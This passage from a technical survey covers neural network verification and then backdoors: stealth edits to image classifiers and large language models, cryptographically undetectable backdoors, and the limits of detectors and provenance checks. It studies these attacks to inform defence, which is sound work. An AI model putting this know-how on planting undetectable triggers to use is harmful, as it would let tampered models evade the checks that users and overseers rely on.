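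*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts verifying the updated network from the earlier division into cases. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses small sets of conflicting constraints from the old proof to guide the verification of quantised and pruned networks. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that even small weight changes can alter activation patterns, so a verifier that reuses old bounds and unit states has to recheck them or widen the bounds. After a structural change, such as a new layer, the old bounds and states may be unusable.

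Proofs can also share intermediate results called templates. A template is a box of values after some layer k from which the verifier has proved that the rest of the network gives a permitted answer. If the values from another region fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, calculate how much time this can save. If a share ρ of the regions fits, and all L layers take equally long, the saving is at most

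ρ × (L − k) / L

minus the time spent making and checking templates. With seven layers, templates after the third and a 60% match rate, the limit is 34%.

High match rates are hard to achieve because a template has to allow for every unit whose state is undecided in any region it covers. If different regions leave different units undecided, a template that covers many regions becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that templates are unlikely to save time when few units keep a fixed state across the regions. Their tool, which skips templates when they wouldn't help, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

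Their experiments reused proofs for different questions about the same network, so they don't measure how well proofs still hold after the weights change. But a template depends only on the layers after k, so if fine-tuning changes only earlier layers, the template stays valid and the verifier just has to check that the new values still fit inside it. If a later layer changes, the verifier has to prove the template again. Repairing the last layer, often the easiest kind of repair, therefore invalidates every template.

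### When someone plants an error

A certificate proves that the network gives the listed answers, whether or not those answers are right. Papusha and colleagues edited a network to read a "1" as a "7" and warned that such edits are a danger with freely shared networks. They suggested that this tampering may be difficult to detect, because histograms of the biases looked much the same before and after the edit. But a histogram is a weak test because it doesn't show which bias belongs to which unit. The edit also noticeably lowered accuracy on other "1"s.

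Other edits may leave no such clue. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) suppose that a network's owner has a secret set of M test examples and an attacker wants to change the network's answer on a single trigger input. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the change has no visible effect on any of the M examples. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a change that affects only features near one random direction will probably miss every test example. The corresponding upper bound on the risk of discovery doubles when M doubles and shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

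The theorem assumes that the attacker knows roughly how far the test examples' features spread and can find an input whose features closely match the chosen direction. In one calculation with 2,500 test examples and 200 features, the edit goes undetected with a probability of at least 95.6% if the match is within 1%. At 5%, the guaranteed probability drops to 10.5%, and at 10% this theorem gives no guarantee. A second theorem, with stronger assumptions about the test data, still guarantees 88.6% at 10%.

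Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, prove a related result about changing a language model's response to one prompt. The probability that a random other prompt activates the edit is at most

2^(−(1 + d)/2)

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' features, a measure of how easily one random prompt can be separated from another. With d = 19 the limit is about 1 in 1,000, and with d = 39 about 1 in a million. The guarantee covers prompts drawn from the distribution used to measure d, so it may not hold for prompts that closely resemble the trigger. If the attacker picks the trigger at random, a similar bound applies to any fixed test prompt, with d measured on the possible triggers. The same property that lets a developer correct one answer without disturbing others thus lets an attacker plant one.

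Ordinary test accuracy can't rule out a planted error. Even after 3,000 random tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be 0.1%, and a single trigger can be far rarer than that.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor can let someone with a secret key control a network's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in the cryptographic sense, meaning that any efficient way of detecting them would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

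The first result applies to any classifier, as long as the tester can run the network but can't see its weights. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored networks differ. The second result applies when the tester also sees the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random units, and assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve.

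*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has harmless random noise in its weights. It assumes that sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data) is hard, and that the original's margins are large enough that the noise doesn't change its answers. In the experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which someone who knew the original's accuracy might notice.

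For a narrower class of networks, even unlimited computing power barely helps a detector. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no detector has an advantage of more than about √(m/n) in telling backdoored networks from clean ones. The backdoor's key gives its holder pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Clean networks contain such pairs too, so finding one by brute force would not prove that anyone had tampered with the network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find these pairs efficiently in a clean network.

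These theorems also limit what verifiers can do. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust. But if it runs efficiently and can't distinguish that network from a clean one, it must almost always fail to certify the clean one too. None of the theorems covers repairs found with a logic solver or a linear program, so they don't show whether someone could hide a planted repair equally well.

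### What a recipient can check

Users could check a network's origin. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a client can verify that a network resulted from stated training steps on stated data. The starting weights must match a trusted cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes proofs that a network differs from a trusted original only in permitted ways, such as a small number of changed weights. The paper shows that if the changes have no such structure, the work of checking must grow in proportion to the size of the network.

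A rule that allows changes to a few weights could permit a harmful stealth edit, because such an edit may alter only one unit. Checking records of the training steps can also fail to reveal a backdoor, because the 2022 constructions for random units tamper only with the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply those numbers.

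A recipient with a trusted copy of the original can compare the two networks weight by weight. If the repair was supposed to change one layer, all the others should be identical. The comparison shows which weights changed, but a correct repair and a planted error can look alike. If the recipient also has the repair set, it is safer to review the listed answers and then run the repair on the trusted copy. This avoids relying on the sender's weights, though it doesn't remove errors already in the original or ones the reviewer missed in the list.

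Further training is an unreliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers, the attack became less successful only in some cases. Training from scratch removes the inherited weights, but it is expensive and doesn't help if the data are poisoned. After any retraining that changes the weights, the repair has to be checked again.

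For some tasks, a backdoor can be removed without being found. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around like a clock, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u and has the program calculate (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right. They prove similar results for tasks in which the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, but nobody knows such a formula for recognising photographs. Averaging the network's answers over noisy copies of an input applies more widely, but it fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers all around that input.

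Region verification doesn't depend on where the weights came from. If a verifier proves that the answer is right throughout a region, no trigger exists there, though there may be one just outside it. For a network from an untrusted source, the proof also has to account for rounding in the deployed network. Otherwise, an attacker can choose weights that produce a false certificate, as happened in experiments by Szász and colleagues and by Murray.
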